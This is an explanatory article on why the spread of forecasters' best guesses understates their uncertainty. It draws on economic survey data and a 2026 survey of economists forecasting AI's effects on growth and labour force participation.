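# When disagreement between best guesses is mistaken for uncertainty in AI forecasts and model ensembles

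## How does disagreement between forecasters differ from uncertainty?

A forecast of an unknown number, such as next year's inflation rate or the year a technology will arrive, usually reaches the public as a single figure. The forecaster has a range of possibilities in mind, some likelier than others, but most surveys collect only a single figure from each person. The disagreement between these figures is easy to measure, while the ranges rarely can be measured, so economists and commentators have long used disagreement to estimate uncertainty. If the figures are close together, they treat the outlook as fairly certain. Engineers do something similar in machine learning when they train several models on the same task and use the spread of the answers to judge how far to trust them.

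Using the spread of forecasters' best guesses to measure their uncertainty can be badly misleading. Five people may name nearly the same year while each is unsure by a decade. The spread of their answers will then make an extreme outcome look almost impossible, even though all five give it a real chance.

Economists had drawn this distinction clearly by 1987, when Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros first published *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (reprinted as Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1992). By consensus they meant agreement among single-figure forecasts, and by uncertainty they meant how widely one forecaster spreads probability over the possible outcomes. They described all four combinations of high or low consensus with high or low uncertainty. They thought high consensus was more likely to accompany low uncertainty, and low consensus high uncertainty, because a run of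 good forecasts should both make each forecaster more confident and bring the forecasts closer together. But they also explained why forecasts might cluster however confident the forecasters were: forecasters use much the same public data and methods, and some may not want to stray far from the prevailing view. They thought measurement was needed to tell whether agreement could stand in for certainty.

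*What Does Disagreement Tell Us about Uncertainty?* (2015), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics, uses a simplified example with two forecasters. If the range around each forecast widens but the forecasts themselves stay the same, a survey that collects only the forecasts will return exactly the same data.

### The terms

A *best guess*, or point forecast, is the single number a forecaster gives as a prediction. A *full distribution* is the set of probabilities that one forecaster gives to all the possible outcomes. A Banque de France post on the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a 50% probability to inflation close to 2%, 30% to inflation between 1% and 2%, and 20% to inflation above 3%. This forecaster's best guess would probably be 2%, which is both the most likely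 value (the mode) and the midpoint of the probability (the median). The mean, which weights every outcome by its probability, is slightly higher because of the 20% probability of inflation above 3%.

A *quantile* is a value with a stated share of the probability below it. The median is the 50% quantile, and in the example 3% is the 80% quantile. A *tail probability* is the probability of an outcome beyond an extreme threshold, here 20% for inflation above 3%. If the forecaster reports only "2%", readers get none of this information.

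*Individual uncertainty* is the width of one forecaster's full distribution, and *disagreement* is the spread of best guesses across forecasters. Both are usually measured by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For disagreement, the average is over the forecasters' guesses. For individual uncertainty, it is over the outcomes that one forecaster considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to read because it is in the original units, such as years or percentage points. In a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

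In practice, measurements of individual uncertainty are rougher than measurements of disagreement. Surveys that ask for full distributions have each forecaster divide 100% among ranges, or bins. The European Central Bank's survey had 14 bins for inflation until late 2024, when it moved to a finer grid around zero (Vansteenberghe, *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, 2024). The analyst then has to decide where the probability lies within each bin. *Uncertainty and Disagreement in Economic Prediction* (Boero, Smith and Wallis, 2008), a study of the Bank of England's survey of outside forecasters, placed it at the midpoint and treated the open-ended bins as twice as wide as the others. Such choices matter when an open-ended bin holds a lot of probability. In the inflation example above, counting "above 3%" as 3.5% gives a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, and counting it as 4% gives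 0.9.

### How the two add up

When several forecasters have each supplied a full distribution, the simplest way to combine them is to average the probabilities they give each outcome. The result is the *pooled distribution*, or linear pool (other ways of combining distributions can give a different width). Drawing an outcome from the pool is equivalent to picking a forecaster at random and then drawing from that forecaster's distribution.

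A draw can land away from the pool's overall mean for two reasons. The forecaster's own mean may differ from the group's, and the outcome may differ from the forecaster's own mean. Add these two distances, square the sum, and average over all possible draws. Squaring produces a cross term, the product of the two distances, but it averages to zero, because each forecaster's possible outcomes balance around that forecaster's own mean. Two squares remain. This is the law of total variance:

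pooled variance = average individual variance + variance of the individual means

In symbols, for n forecasters with means μᵢ and variances σᵢ², and with μ̄ for the average of the means:

σ²(pool) = (1/n) Σ σᵢ² + (1/n) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The second term is disagreement, provided that the best guesses are means. Boero and colleagues point out that disagreement, a popular proxy for uncertainty, is therefore a component of it. But the best guesses alone give no information about the size of the first term. That term cannot be negative, so the variance of the means never exceeds the variance of the pool, though it can be smaller by any amount.

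Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that for a large family of measures of spread, not just variance, the pool's uncertainty equals the average individual uncertainty plus a disagreement term. This term depends only on how far each pair of forecasters differs. Some of these measures compare whole distributions, so they count two forecasters with the same mean but different widths as disagreeing, which variance does not.

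### Two groups of five

Suppose five forecasters each give a normal distribution for the year some technology will arrive. Their distributions are centred on 2031, 2032, 2033, 2034 and 2035, each with a standard deviation of 6 years. (Distributions this wide put some probability on years already past. A real forecaster would cut that part off, which would change the figures but not the conclusion.) A second group of five gives normal distributions centred on 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2070, each with a standard deviation of 3 years.

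| | Close centres, wide curves | Distant centres, narrow curves |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual variance | 36 | 9 |
| Variance of the centres | 2 | 200 |
| Pooled variance | 38 | 209 |
| Disagreement as a share of the pooled variance | about 5% | about 96% |
| Standard deviation of the centres | 1.4 years | 14.1 years |
| Standard deviation of the pool | 6.2 years | 14.5 years |

In the first group, someone who sees only the five guesses and fits a normal curve to them gets a standard deviation of 1.4 years. On that curve, 2045 is more than eight standard deviations from the centre, and the chance of a later arrival is roughly one in a hundred million billion. The forecasters' own probabilities of arrival after 2045 are much higher, ranging from about 1% for the one centred on 2031 to nearly 5% for the one centred on 2035. The pool's probability is the average of all five, about 2.6%.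 The fitted curve's probability is lower than even the lowest of the five forecasters' probabilities by a factor of hundreds of trillions.

In the second group, the spread of the guesses is an excellent substitute for total uncertainty, at least for estimating the variance. Ignoring the widths of the individual forecasts changes the standard deviation by about 2%.

Professional forecasters in the euro area have lately resembled the first group. The Banque de France reports that their inflation forecasts for 2026 all converged near the 2% target, so disagreement was very low, but the range of outcomes each forecaster considered possible remained exceptionally wide. At the end of 2025, its index of individual uncertainty was in the top tenth of readings since 1999. The index corrects for expected inflation, because a forecaster's uncertainty depends partly on how high they expect inflation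 to be. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) measures this effect over more than a hundred rounds of the survey. The average individual variance does not change with the average forecast when that forecast is below 2%, but above 2% the variance rises by 0.86 squared percentage points for each further percentage point of expected inflation.

### Where the identity stops

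The law of total variance is exact only for means and variances, but people often apply it, or the intuition behind it, to other quantities.

Best guesses are most often medians, and the spread of medians can understate or overstate the uncertainty in the pooled forecast. Suppose one forecaster is sure of 2030, and another gives 60% to 2030 and 40% to 2060. Both medians are 2030, as are both modes, so neither measure shows any disagreement. The means are 2030 and 2042, and their variance is 36, a quarter of the pooled variance of 144. Now suppose one forecaster gives 51% to 2030 and 49% to 2040, and the other gives 51% to 2050 and 49% to 2040. The medians are twenty years apart and have a variance of 100, but the pooled variance is only 51 because both forecasters give 2040 a 49% chance. The variance of the medians is therefore about twice the pooled variance, whereas the variance of the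 means can never exceed it.

How much this matters depends on what forecasters report when asked for a single number. Boero and colleagues found differences between the point forecasts and the means of the distributions in the Bank of England's data. They also cite work on the American survey in which point forecasts that differed from the centre of the distribution tended to be more favourable, with lower inflation and higher growth. But the vast majority of the European Central Bank's forecasters said in a special questionnaire that their point forecast was the mean, according to the economists' reply to a reader of their Liberty Street Economics post. Treating point forecasts as means is therefore tolerable for inflation a year ahead. It is much less safe for the date of an event that may be very late or may not happen. A distribution that gives any probability to "never" has no finite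 mean, so the forecaster has little choice but to report a median or a mode.

A smaller mistake is to add or average standard deviations instead of variances. In the first group above, adding the standard deviations of 1.4 and 6 gives 7.4, but the pool's standard deviation is 6.2. Zarnowitz and Lambros worked with average standard deviations, and Boero and colleagues note that the identity does not hold for these.

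Disagreement never overstates the pooled variance, but it can overstate a tail probability. Suppose two forecasters have best guesses of 0 and 10, each with a normal distribution of standard deviation 3. One of the two guesses is above 9, so counting guesses gives a 50% chance of an outcome above 9. The forecaster centred on 10 gives that outcome only 63%, and the forecaster centred on 0 gives it about 0.1%, so the pooled probability is 32%. The count is too high because the guess of 10 is only just above the threshold, and over a third of that forecaster's probability lies below it. If the threshold is 11 instead, the count is too low, because no guess is above 11 but the pooled probability is still 18%.

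When a threshold lies beyond every guess, a plain count returns zero, so it can only understate the tail. A smooth curve fitted to the guesses can also overstate it. In the second group of five, a normal curve fitted to the centres gives a 1.7% chance of arrival after 2080. The pool gives less than 0.01%, because the forecaster with the latest guess, 2070, is fairly sure of it. The fitted curve has almost exactly the right variance, but its tail is too fat by a factor of about two hundred because the pool has five separate humps rather than a bell shape. Someone who needs a tail probability should therefore ask the forecasters for it directly instead of deriving it from a variance.

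### Three things called uncertainty

Part of the confusion comes from the word "uncertainty", which can refer to how unsure the average forecaster is, how spread out the pooled forecast is, or how far off the consensus will be.

The average individual's uncertainty is how unsure a typical participant is. It is 6 years in the first group and 3 years in the second. According to Boero and colleagues, a measure of this kind is preferred in most of the literature on the American survey because disagreement does not affect it. Their version is the square root of the average individual variance.

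The pool's uncertainty includes the disagreement. It suits a reader who trusts each forecaster equally. Including the disagreement makes almost no difference for the first group (6.2 years against 6). For the second group, the pool's uncertainty is nearly five times the average individual's, because each of the five forecasters is confident but the reader can't tell which one to believe.

The error of the consensus is the distance between the average forecast and what happens, so nobody can calculate it from the forecasts alone. *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* (Lahiri, Peng and Sheng, 2021) starts from an identity much like the law of total variance, but with the true outcome included, in which the average squared error of the individual forecasts equals the squared error of their average plus the disagreement. Suppose that the technology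 in the first group arrives in 2045. The five forecasts miss by 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10 years, and the average of the squares is 146. The consensus of 2033 misses by 12 years, which squared is 144. The remaining 2 is the disagreement, the only part that could be calculated before the technology arrived.

Lahiri and colleagues set aside individual biases, which they find to be tiny, and divide the rest of each forecaster's error into two parts. The common part comes from shocks that nobody foresaw, and the individual part comes from that forecaster's own information, model and judgment. Averaging n forecasts cuts the variance of the individual part to one nth of its size for a typical forecaster, but it doesn't reduce the common part, the shared error. Suppose the common part has a variance of 36 and the individual part a variance of 2, so that a typical forecaster's error has a variance of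 38. Averaging five forecasts lowers the variance to 36.4, and averaging five hundred lowers it only to 36.004.

The conventional measure of a consensus forecast's uncertainty is the consensus's own past error. With many forecasters, individual errors largely average out, so this measure reflects only the error they share. Lahiri and colleagues object that it leaves out disagreement, and argue for using the typical error of a forecaster drawn at random from the panel, which includes it. The choice matters little when forecasters mostly agree. When they disagree widely, the two measures give very different results, and the right one depends on why the guesses differ.

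The five centres may be noisy estimates of the same true date. If so, the noise partly cancels, and the average, 2050, is a better guess than most of the five. But the forecasters' stated standard deviations of 3 years are then far too small, because their actual errors must be several times larger. Alternatively, the centres may come from rival theories of which at most one is correct, in which case averaging doesn't cancel the errors. Only one of the five forecasters expects a date near 2050, and if each theory is equally likely to be right, the consensus will typically miss by about 14 years, the pool's figure. The guesses look the same in both cases, so choosing between them requires knowing how the forecasters reached their numbers.

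Charts of survey results often show a fourth quantity, which readers easily mistake for one of the other three. This is the standard error of the average guess, which is the standard deviation of the guesses divided by the square root of their number. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) explains it with blood sugar. If 36 people have a mean reading of 106 milligrams per decilitre with a standard deviation of 30, the standard error is 30 divided by 6, or 5. The range within two standard errors of the mean, 96 to 116, very probably contains the mean of the whole population. But it doesn't predict another individual's reading, which may well be anywhere from 46 to 166, the range within two standard deviations of the mean.

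For the first group of forecasters, the standard error is 1.4 divided by the square root of 5, a little over seven months (the usual correction for small samples makes it eight and a half). With five hundred forecasters and the same spread, it would be about three weeks. Each of the five hundred would still be unsure by 6 years, so the standard error cannot be the average individual's uncertainty. The pooled distribution would be as wide as before, since adding more of the same distributions doesn't change their average. The consensus could still be wrong by 12 years, because the standard error covers only the individual part of the error, which averaging removes, and not the common part. An error bar of three weeks either side of 2033 correctly estimates only how far the average guess would probably move if the survey went to a different five hundred people from the same profession.

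## When does the spread of best guesses track forecast error?

In the 1970s inflation was high and erratic, and economists wanted to know whether uncertainty about it was itself harmful, for instance by discouraging firms from hiring. They needed a measure of that uncertainty going back many years, but hardly anyone had collected full probability distributions from forecasters. They did have a long record of point forecasts from the Livingston survey, a twice-yearly poll of economists run by Joseph Livingston, a financial columnist in Philadelphia. Several researchers took the standard deviation of these forecasts, called it inflation uncertainty and used it in equations for employment and interest rates. Zarnowitz and Lambros reviewed this work and found that the results conflicted even on whether a wider spread went with higher or lower interest rates.

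Few people had checked the assumption behind these equations. Bomberger and Frazer had tried in 1981, and found that the spread in the Livingston survey rose and fell with the forecasters' past errors (squared correlation 0.77). Zarnowitz and Lambros thought this suggestive but inconclusive. Forecasters can be unsure because of past errors, but also because the latest data give mixed signals or policy might change. The Livingston forecasters' errors also tended to persist from one survey to the next, which alone could have produced much of the correlation. A proper test needed point forecasts and probabilities from the same people.

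### Matched forecasts from the same people

From 1968, the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research polled professional forecasters every quarter in what is now the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They asked for point forecasts of many variables, and also for probabilities on two of them, the growth of gross national product (GNP) at current prices and the growth of its price deflator, a broad measure of inflation. Zarnowitz and Lambros used forecasts for the years 1969 to 1981 from the 80 people who had answered at least twelve rounds. They matched about 1,700 distributions for each variable with the same people's point forecasts. On average, the point forecasts nearly coincided with the means of the distributions, so the spread of the point forecasts is close to the disagreement term in the law of total variance.

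The forecasters predicted each year's growth four times, first about four and a half quarters before the year ended and last about one and a half quarters before. The figures below are averages across years, in percentage points.

| Quarters until the target year ends | 1½ | 2½ | 3½ | 4½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: standard deviation of point forecasts | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Inflation: average individual standard deviation | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
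| GNP growth: standard deviation of point forecasts | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| GNP growth: average individual standard deviation | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The spread was smaller than individual uncertainty in seven of the eight comparisons. The gap was largest at the shortest horizon, where the spread was less than half the individual uncertainty. By then the forecasters had seen several quarters of the same published data, which drew their point forecasts together but narrowed their distributions only a little. Squaring the averages for spread and individual uncertainty shows roughly how much each contributed to the pooled variance. Disagreement accounted for less than a fifth of that variance at the shortest horizon. At the longest, it accounted for about 40% for inflation and 57% for GNP growth.

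The spread also swung much more from year to year than individual uncertainty did. Zarnowitz and Lambros doubted that actual uncertainty about spending and prices could vary so much. They concluded that the spread probably often understates the level of uncertainty and may overstate its changes.

Even so, the spread and individual uncertainty tended to move together. With all four horizons pooled, their correlation was 0.71 for GNP growth and 0.53 for inflation. At single horizons it ranged from −0.28 to 0.76, with both negative values at the shortest horizon. Each single-horizon correlation uses only 10 to 13 years of data, so none is precise. The effect was also small. In Zarnowitz and Lambros's linear fit to the pooled inflation data, doubling the spread from 0.3 to 0.6 points raises individual uncertainty from 0.79 to 0.85, or 7%.

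### The error that cancels out

These comparisons concern how unsure the forecasters said they were, not how wrong they turn out to be. Splitting their error into a shared part and an individual part shows why the spread of best guesses can miss most of it, since the shared part doesn't affect the spread.

Let x be the true outcome, c the common error, with variance C, and eᵢ one forecaster's individual, or private, error, with variance E. Each best guess is then

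fᵢ = x + c + eᵢ

Suppose that both errors average zero over many occasions, that private errors are independent of the common error, and that one forecaster's private error has no connection with another's. The average of N guesses is then

f̄ = x + c + ē

where ē is the average private error. Subtracting the average from one forecaster's guess gives

fᵢ − f̄ = eᵢ − ē

The truth has dropped out, and so has the common error. Disagreement consists entirely of such differences, so no way of measuring it can recover c. Three results follow:

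- expected disagreement (with the usual correction for small samples) = E
- variance of one forecaster's error = C + E
- variance of the average forecast's error = C + E/N

If C = 4, E = 1 and N = 20, the guesses have a standard deviation of 1, but a single forecaster typically misses by √5, or about 2.2, and the consensus by √4.05, or about 2.0. With 200 forecasters, the consensus would still miss by about 2.0. Any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, so averaging all 20 improves accuracy only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters would.

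The mistake distorts probabilities most in the tails. Someone who centres a normal curve on the consensus and gives it a standard deviation of 1 will put the chance of a miss larger than 4 at about 1 in 16,000. The actual chance is about 1 in 21 if the errors are normal. The same person's 95% range will contain the truth about 67% of the time.

The spread can also overstate the error of the consensus. If C is zero, the twenty forecasters' private errors largely cancel and the consensus misses by only 0.22, less than a quarter of the spread. In this model the spread equals the typical error of the consensus only when the common and private variances are about equal. Nobody can tell from the guesses whether they are, because the guesses contain no information about C.

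The spread tracks changes in the consensus's error only if the two variances, C and E, rise and fall together. If C stays at 4 while E rises from 1 to 4, the spread doubles, but the typical error of the consensus rises only from 2.01 to 2.05. If C instead rises from 4 to 16 while E stays at 1, the consensus's error doubles, but the spread does not change.

The spread of best guesses and forecast error may well rise together. When an economy is hard to read, surprises are larger and forecasters have more room to interpret it differently. But the pull of the prevailing view narrows the spread. In an earlier draft of their paper, Zarnowitz and Lambros suggested that forecasters may cluster more closely when little can be known about the future. The spread would then shrink just when forecasters' shared error is likely to be large.

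### Horizon and turbulence

Lahiri and Sheng (2010) showed in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement* that aggregate forecast uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variability that forecasters expect from future aggregate shocks, which hit the whole economy and so affect everyone's forecast. Disagreement is therefore a reliable proxy for uncertainty when that variability is small, or at least steady, which depends on the length of the forecast horizon and the stability of the period.

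Disagreement usually makes up a smaller share of forecast error at longer horizons because shocks accumulate. In their later paper, Lahiri and colleagues write the common error as the sum of all the shocks that arrive between the forecast and the end of the target period. Suppose that each quarter brings an independent shock with a variance of 0.25, and that E stays at 1. Disagreement then makes up 80% of a forecaster's error variance one quarter ahead, 50% a year ahead and 17% five years ahead. In practice E usually grows with the horizon too, as it did in the American survey, so the share declines more slowly than this. Turbulence also lowers the share. If the variance of each quarter's shock rises to 1, disagreement's share a year ahead falls from 50% to 20%, even though the forecasters disagree just as much.

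Lahiri and Sheng tested the argument on the distributions in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and report direct evidence for it. Earlier results from the same survey partly fit the argument when the spread is compared with actual errors, although they seem to contradict it when the spread is compared with individual uncertainty, which it fell furthest below at the shortest horizon. Zarnowitz and Lambros give the average error of the consensus at each horizon and the standard deviation of those errors over the years, and the typical miss is the square root of the sum of their squares. For inflation, the typical miss was 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.9 points, from the shortest horizon to the longest. The spread was about two thirds of the typical miss at the shortest horizon and under two fifths at the longest. In the model's terms, C was roughly twice E with a quarter and a half to go, and seven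 times E with more than a year to go. The forecasters' own distributions did not track their errors either, since they were too wide at the shortest horizon and far too narrow at the longest.

GNP growth does not fit this pattern. The consensus missed by 1.2 to 1.4 points at every horizon, so the spread was closest to the typical miss at the longest horizon and less than a third of it at the shortest. Data revisions may be part of the reason. All the forecasters worked from the same early estimates of GNP, which statisticians later changed, and errors in those estimates affect a forecast made late in the year as much as one made early. Shared error can therefore come from existing data as well as from future events. Binder, McElroy and Sheng, in *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, model forecasters who use both private and public information, with shocks to each. An error in private information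 adds to disagreement, while an error in public data moves all the forecasts in the same direction.

### Estimating the missing part

An analyst can't detect the common error by comparing the guesses, but it does show up in the record of past misses. If the model holds and its variances are stable, the average squared error of the consensus over many years approaches C + E/N, so the analyst can use that average to estimate C, then add today's disagreement to the estimate.

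Policymakers already use past errors in this way. Since November 2007, members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee have had to say whether the uncertainty around their projections is larger or smaller than usual. The economists Reifschneider and Tulip gave them a benchmark for what is usual by averaging the typical past errors of private and government forecasters. Lahiri and colleagues object that this benchmark is too low whenever some forecasters are more accurate than others, and that one should instead average the squared errors and then take the square root. The difference can be small when most of the error is common to all forecasters. For example, if C = 4 and the private variance is 0 for half the forecasters and 2 for the other half, the benchmark is 2.22 and the corrected figure is 2.24.

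A more serious weakness is that past errors give an average over the years that produced them, whereas disagreement is measured from current forecasts. After two calm decades, the estimate of C will be low, and it will stay low until the next large shock has already caused large errors.

### Evidence from newer surveys

The European Central Bank's survey has more than 25 years of data that can be used to separate each forecaster's own uncertainty from the disagreement between forecasters. In *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, Vansteenberghe measures both parts of the pooled variance for inflation a year ahead and relates each to the average forecast. When that forecast is at the 2% target, the average individual variance is 0.383 and disagreement is 0.038, so individual uncertainty makes up about nine tenths of the total. In standard deviations, individual uncertainty is 0.6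 percentage points and disagreement is 0.2.

Disagreement's share of the total changes as expected inflation moves away from the target, and it changes differently on each side. When forecasters expect inflation of 1%, the fitted lines put disagreement at 28% of the total. Their best guesses are further apart than at the target, but each forecaster is just as confident, so anyone using disagreement as a proxy would wrongly conclude that individual uncertainty had risen. When forecasters expect 3%, disagreement and individual uncertainty are both much larger, and disagreement's share is 46%. The 46% is rough, because in 2022 and 2023 forecasters put so much probability in the open-ended top bin that Vansteenberghe treats the variances measured in those rounds as orders of magnitude only.

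The same episode shows how large a shared error can be. Euro-area inflation peaked at 10.6%, but the average one-year-ahead forecast never rose much above 5%. The consensus was therefore more than five points too low at the peak, whichever round's forecasts are used.

Forecasters were less sure of their five-year forecasts between 2022 and 2024 than before late 2021, even though the average forecast rose by only about a quarter of a point during those years. Vansteenberghe finds that the average individual variance at that horizon was 0.98 in 2022–2024, about 50% higher than the earlier 0.65. Many would read the small change in the average forecast as a sign that long-term expectations had held.

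In the United States, Krüger finds that disagreement is usually a small part of total uncertainty and occasionally about half of it. He compares two forecasting methods, not individual forecasters. One takes the average point forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and puts a distribution around it based on that average's past errors. The other is a statistical model fitted to past data. Both predict two measures of inflation together, and he splits the pool's uncertainty with a kernel score, one of the family of measures described earlier. For forecasts of the current quarter made between late 1994 and mid-2024, disagreement averages 7% of the total. It rose to 46.6% in the last quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis, and to 52.4% in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic arrived.

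During these jumps, the professional forecasters had seen news from the first weeks of the quarter that the model lacked, and they correctly expected much lower inflation. A reader who knew this had good reason to follow the survey and ignore most of the disagreement.

For forecasts a year ahead, by contrast, disagreement averaged only 3% of the total and never exceeded 16%, and it was small even in the two crisis quarters. Krüger explains that news about the present matters less at this distance because most of the error comes from shocks that arrive after the forecast. This is the common error in the model above. The two methods therefore nearly agreed about inflation a year later at the start of the two worst economic shocks of the period, but their agreement was no evidence that either could predict inflation that far ahead.

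### Why economists still use disagreement

Researchers still use disagreement as a measure of uncertainty partly because it is easy to measure. A forecaster can supply one number far more quickly than a set of probabilities, and researchers can calculate the spread for any collection of forecasts, including old ones made by people they can no longer question. Point forecasts also aren't restricted to preset bins. A forecaster who expected 8% inflation in 2022 could give 8% as a point forecast, but in a distribution could only put probability on "above 5%".

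Disagreement is also known as soon as the forecasts are in, while the error of a one-year forecast isn't known for a year. In 2008 and 2020, anyone watching disagreement among current-quarter forecasts would have seen that something unusual was under way. In the euro area, disagreement widened along with individual uncertainty when expected inflation rose above the target. Together with the positive correlations in the early American data, this is a reasonable case for using a sudden rise in disagreement as a warning.

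The case is weaker outside professional surveys. *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (Gambetti, Korobilis and colleagues, 2023) measures disagreement among American consumers from 1978 to 2020, using a monthly University of Michigan survey that asks whether business conditions are getting better or worse. The index is highest when optimists and pessimists are equally numerous. It tended to be low when the usual measures of economic uncertainty were high, and consumers' views became more alike in recessions. This is partly because most people answer "worse" in a slump, and the index ignores how much worse each of them means. Gambetti and colleagues warn that disagreement among consumers is a different concept from disagreement among professional forecasters. Even so, agreement among consumers would have been falsely reassuring at times, because industrial production and employment fell for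 a long time after uncertainty jumped while consumers agreed, but not after it jumped along with disagreement.

A wide spread guarantees that the forecasters' individual errors are large on average, because their root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the standard deviation of their guesses. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the root-mean-square error is at least 3 points, even if the average guess is exactly right. A standard deviation of 0.2 guarantees only an error of at least 0.2, so the error could still be 5.

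## How much of economists' uncertainty about AI does their disagreement capture?

The surveys described so far mostly ask about inflation and growth a year or two ahead. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists about the American economy in 2030 and 2050, under different assumptions about how quickly AI advances. They collected ranges as well as best guesses, so we can calculate how much of the economists' uncertainty is captured by disagreement between their best guesses. That disagreement captures about a sixth of the variance for economic growth in 2030, and about two fifths for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050.

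### The survey

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample was 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Answering took eight hours on average. About 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey, and the economists who did were less experienced and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues therefore gave more weight to economists from underrepresented groups, with the largest weight 13 times the smallest.

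Each respondent assigned probabilities to three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that would take up to five days, and robots can wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and autonomous AI researchers can do years of work in months or days. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, not how widely people use it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

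Respondents then forecast economic outcomes, both overall and assuming each scenario. For the main outcomes, they gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, with the 10th and 90th enclosing an 80% range. They gave only the 50th percentile, the median, for the slow and moderate scenarios. All the best guesses in this survey are medians. Growth "in 2030" means average annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) over the five years to the start of 2030, and likewise for 2050.

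### From three percentiles to a pool

Splitting the variance requires means and variances, so Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's percentiles. They used a normal distribution for GDP growth and a beta distribution, which stays between a lower and an upper limit, for labour force participation. This gave each person an overall distribution and a distribution for the rapid scenario. Because they had no ranges for the slow and moderate scenarios, they merged the two and calculated the mean and variance the merged scenario must have to combine with the rapid scenario into the overall distribution.

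Some economists' answers left no possible distribution for the merged scenario. Suppose an economist gives the rapid scenario a 30% probability and expects growth of 4.5% there, with a standard deviation of 2 points, but gives an overall mean of 2.5% with a standard deviation of 1 point. The rapid scenario alone contributes 0.3 × (2² + 2²) = 2.4 to the overall variance, but that variance is only 1, so the merged scenario would need a negative variance. Karger and colleagues left such answers out of this analysis.

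They then pooled the remaining distributions. For the rapid scenario, they weighted each economist's distribution in proportion to the probability the economist gave that scenario.

### Splitting the variance four ways

An appendix to the paper illustrates the method with two invented forecasters. Each has a standard deviation of 0.9 points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 points in the merged slow/moderate scenario.

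| | Probability of rapid scenario | Mean growth if rapid | Mean growth if slow/moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

The pool gives the rapid scenario the average probability, 25%. A supplies four fifths of that, so the pool's mean growth in the rapid scenario is 7.6%, close to A's figure. In the slow/moderate scenario it is 2.24%. The gap between the scenarios is 5.36 points, which squared is 28.7. The variance then has four parts:

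- Individual uncertainty within a scenario is the average of the forecasters' own variances: 0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.47.
- Differences between forecasts for the same scenario have a variance of 0.64 in the rapid scenario and 0.038 in the other: 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.038 = 0.19.
- Individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen is the average of p(1 − p), where p is a forecaster's probability for the rapid scenario, times the squared gap: 0.165 × 28.7 = 4.74.
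- Differences between the forecasters' scenario probabilities contribute the variance of p times the squared gap: 0.0225 × 28.7 = 0.65.

The total is 6.05. The table compares the shares in this example with those for the real economists.

| Part of the variance | Example | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
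| Differences between forecasts for the same scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Individual uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Differences between scenario probabilities | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Total standard deviation (points) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6.7 |

For growth in 2030, the two parts that come from differences between economists add up to 16.4% of the variance. The total standard deviation is 1.49 points, so disagreement has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points and individual uncertainty has one of about 1.4. A normal curve centred on the median forecast of 2.5% with a standard deviation of 0.6 gives about a 1 in 50,000 chance that the economy will shrink over the five years. With the total standard deviation of 1.49, the chance is about 1 in 20.

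The sum of the two parts only approximates disagreement in the usual sense, which is the variance of the forecasters' overall means. In the example, A's overall mean is 4.4% and B's is 2.76%, so disagreement is 11% of the total, but the two parts add up to 14%. The sum is too high because A expects more growth than B in one scenario and less in the other, and these differences mostly cancel in the overall means. The sum can also be too low if the forecasters who think rapid progress is more likely also expect more growth in every scenario.

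In this table, 5.2% of the variance is between scenarios, and 4.9 of those 5.2 points are there because each economist is unsure which scenario will happen. Those 4.9 points would remain if all the economists gave identical probabilities. A Twitter thread announcing the results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), mistakenly attributed the 5.2% to "disagreement about AI capabilities themselves".

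Karger and colleagues cite the remaining 0.3% against Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about its future capabilities. The economists did disagree about capabilities, with the middle half of their probabilities for the rapid scenario running from 6.7% to 20%. But this adds little to the variance because they expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher in that scenario than in the others. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about capabilities, though separating them would probably attribute only another one or two percent of the variance to it. Reclassifying disagreement about economics as disagreement about capabilities would barely change the total, which is what matters for judging the spread of best guesses.

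### Participation in 2050

The labour force participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over, outside the armed forces and institutions, who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. For 2050, disagreement between best guesses makes up about 40% of the economists' total variance. Its standard deviation is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the total. A reader who saw only the best guesses would underestimate the uncertainty by about a third, compared with 60% for growth in 2030.

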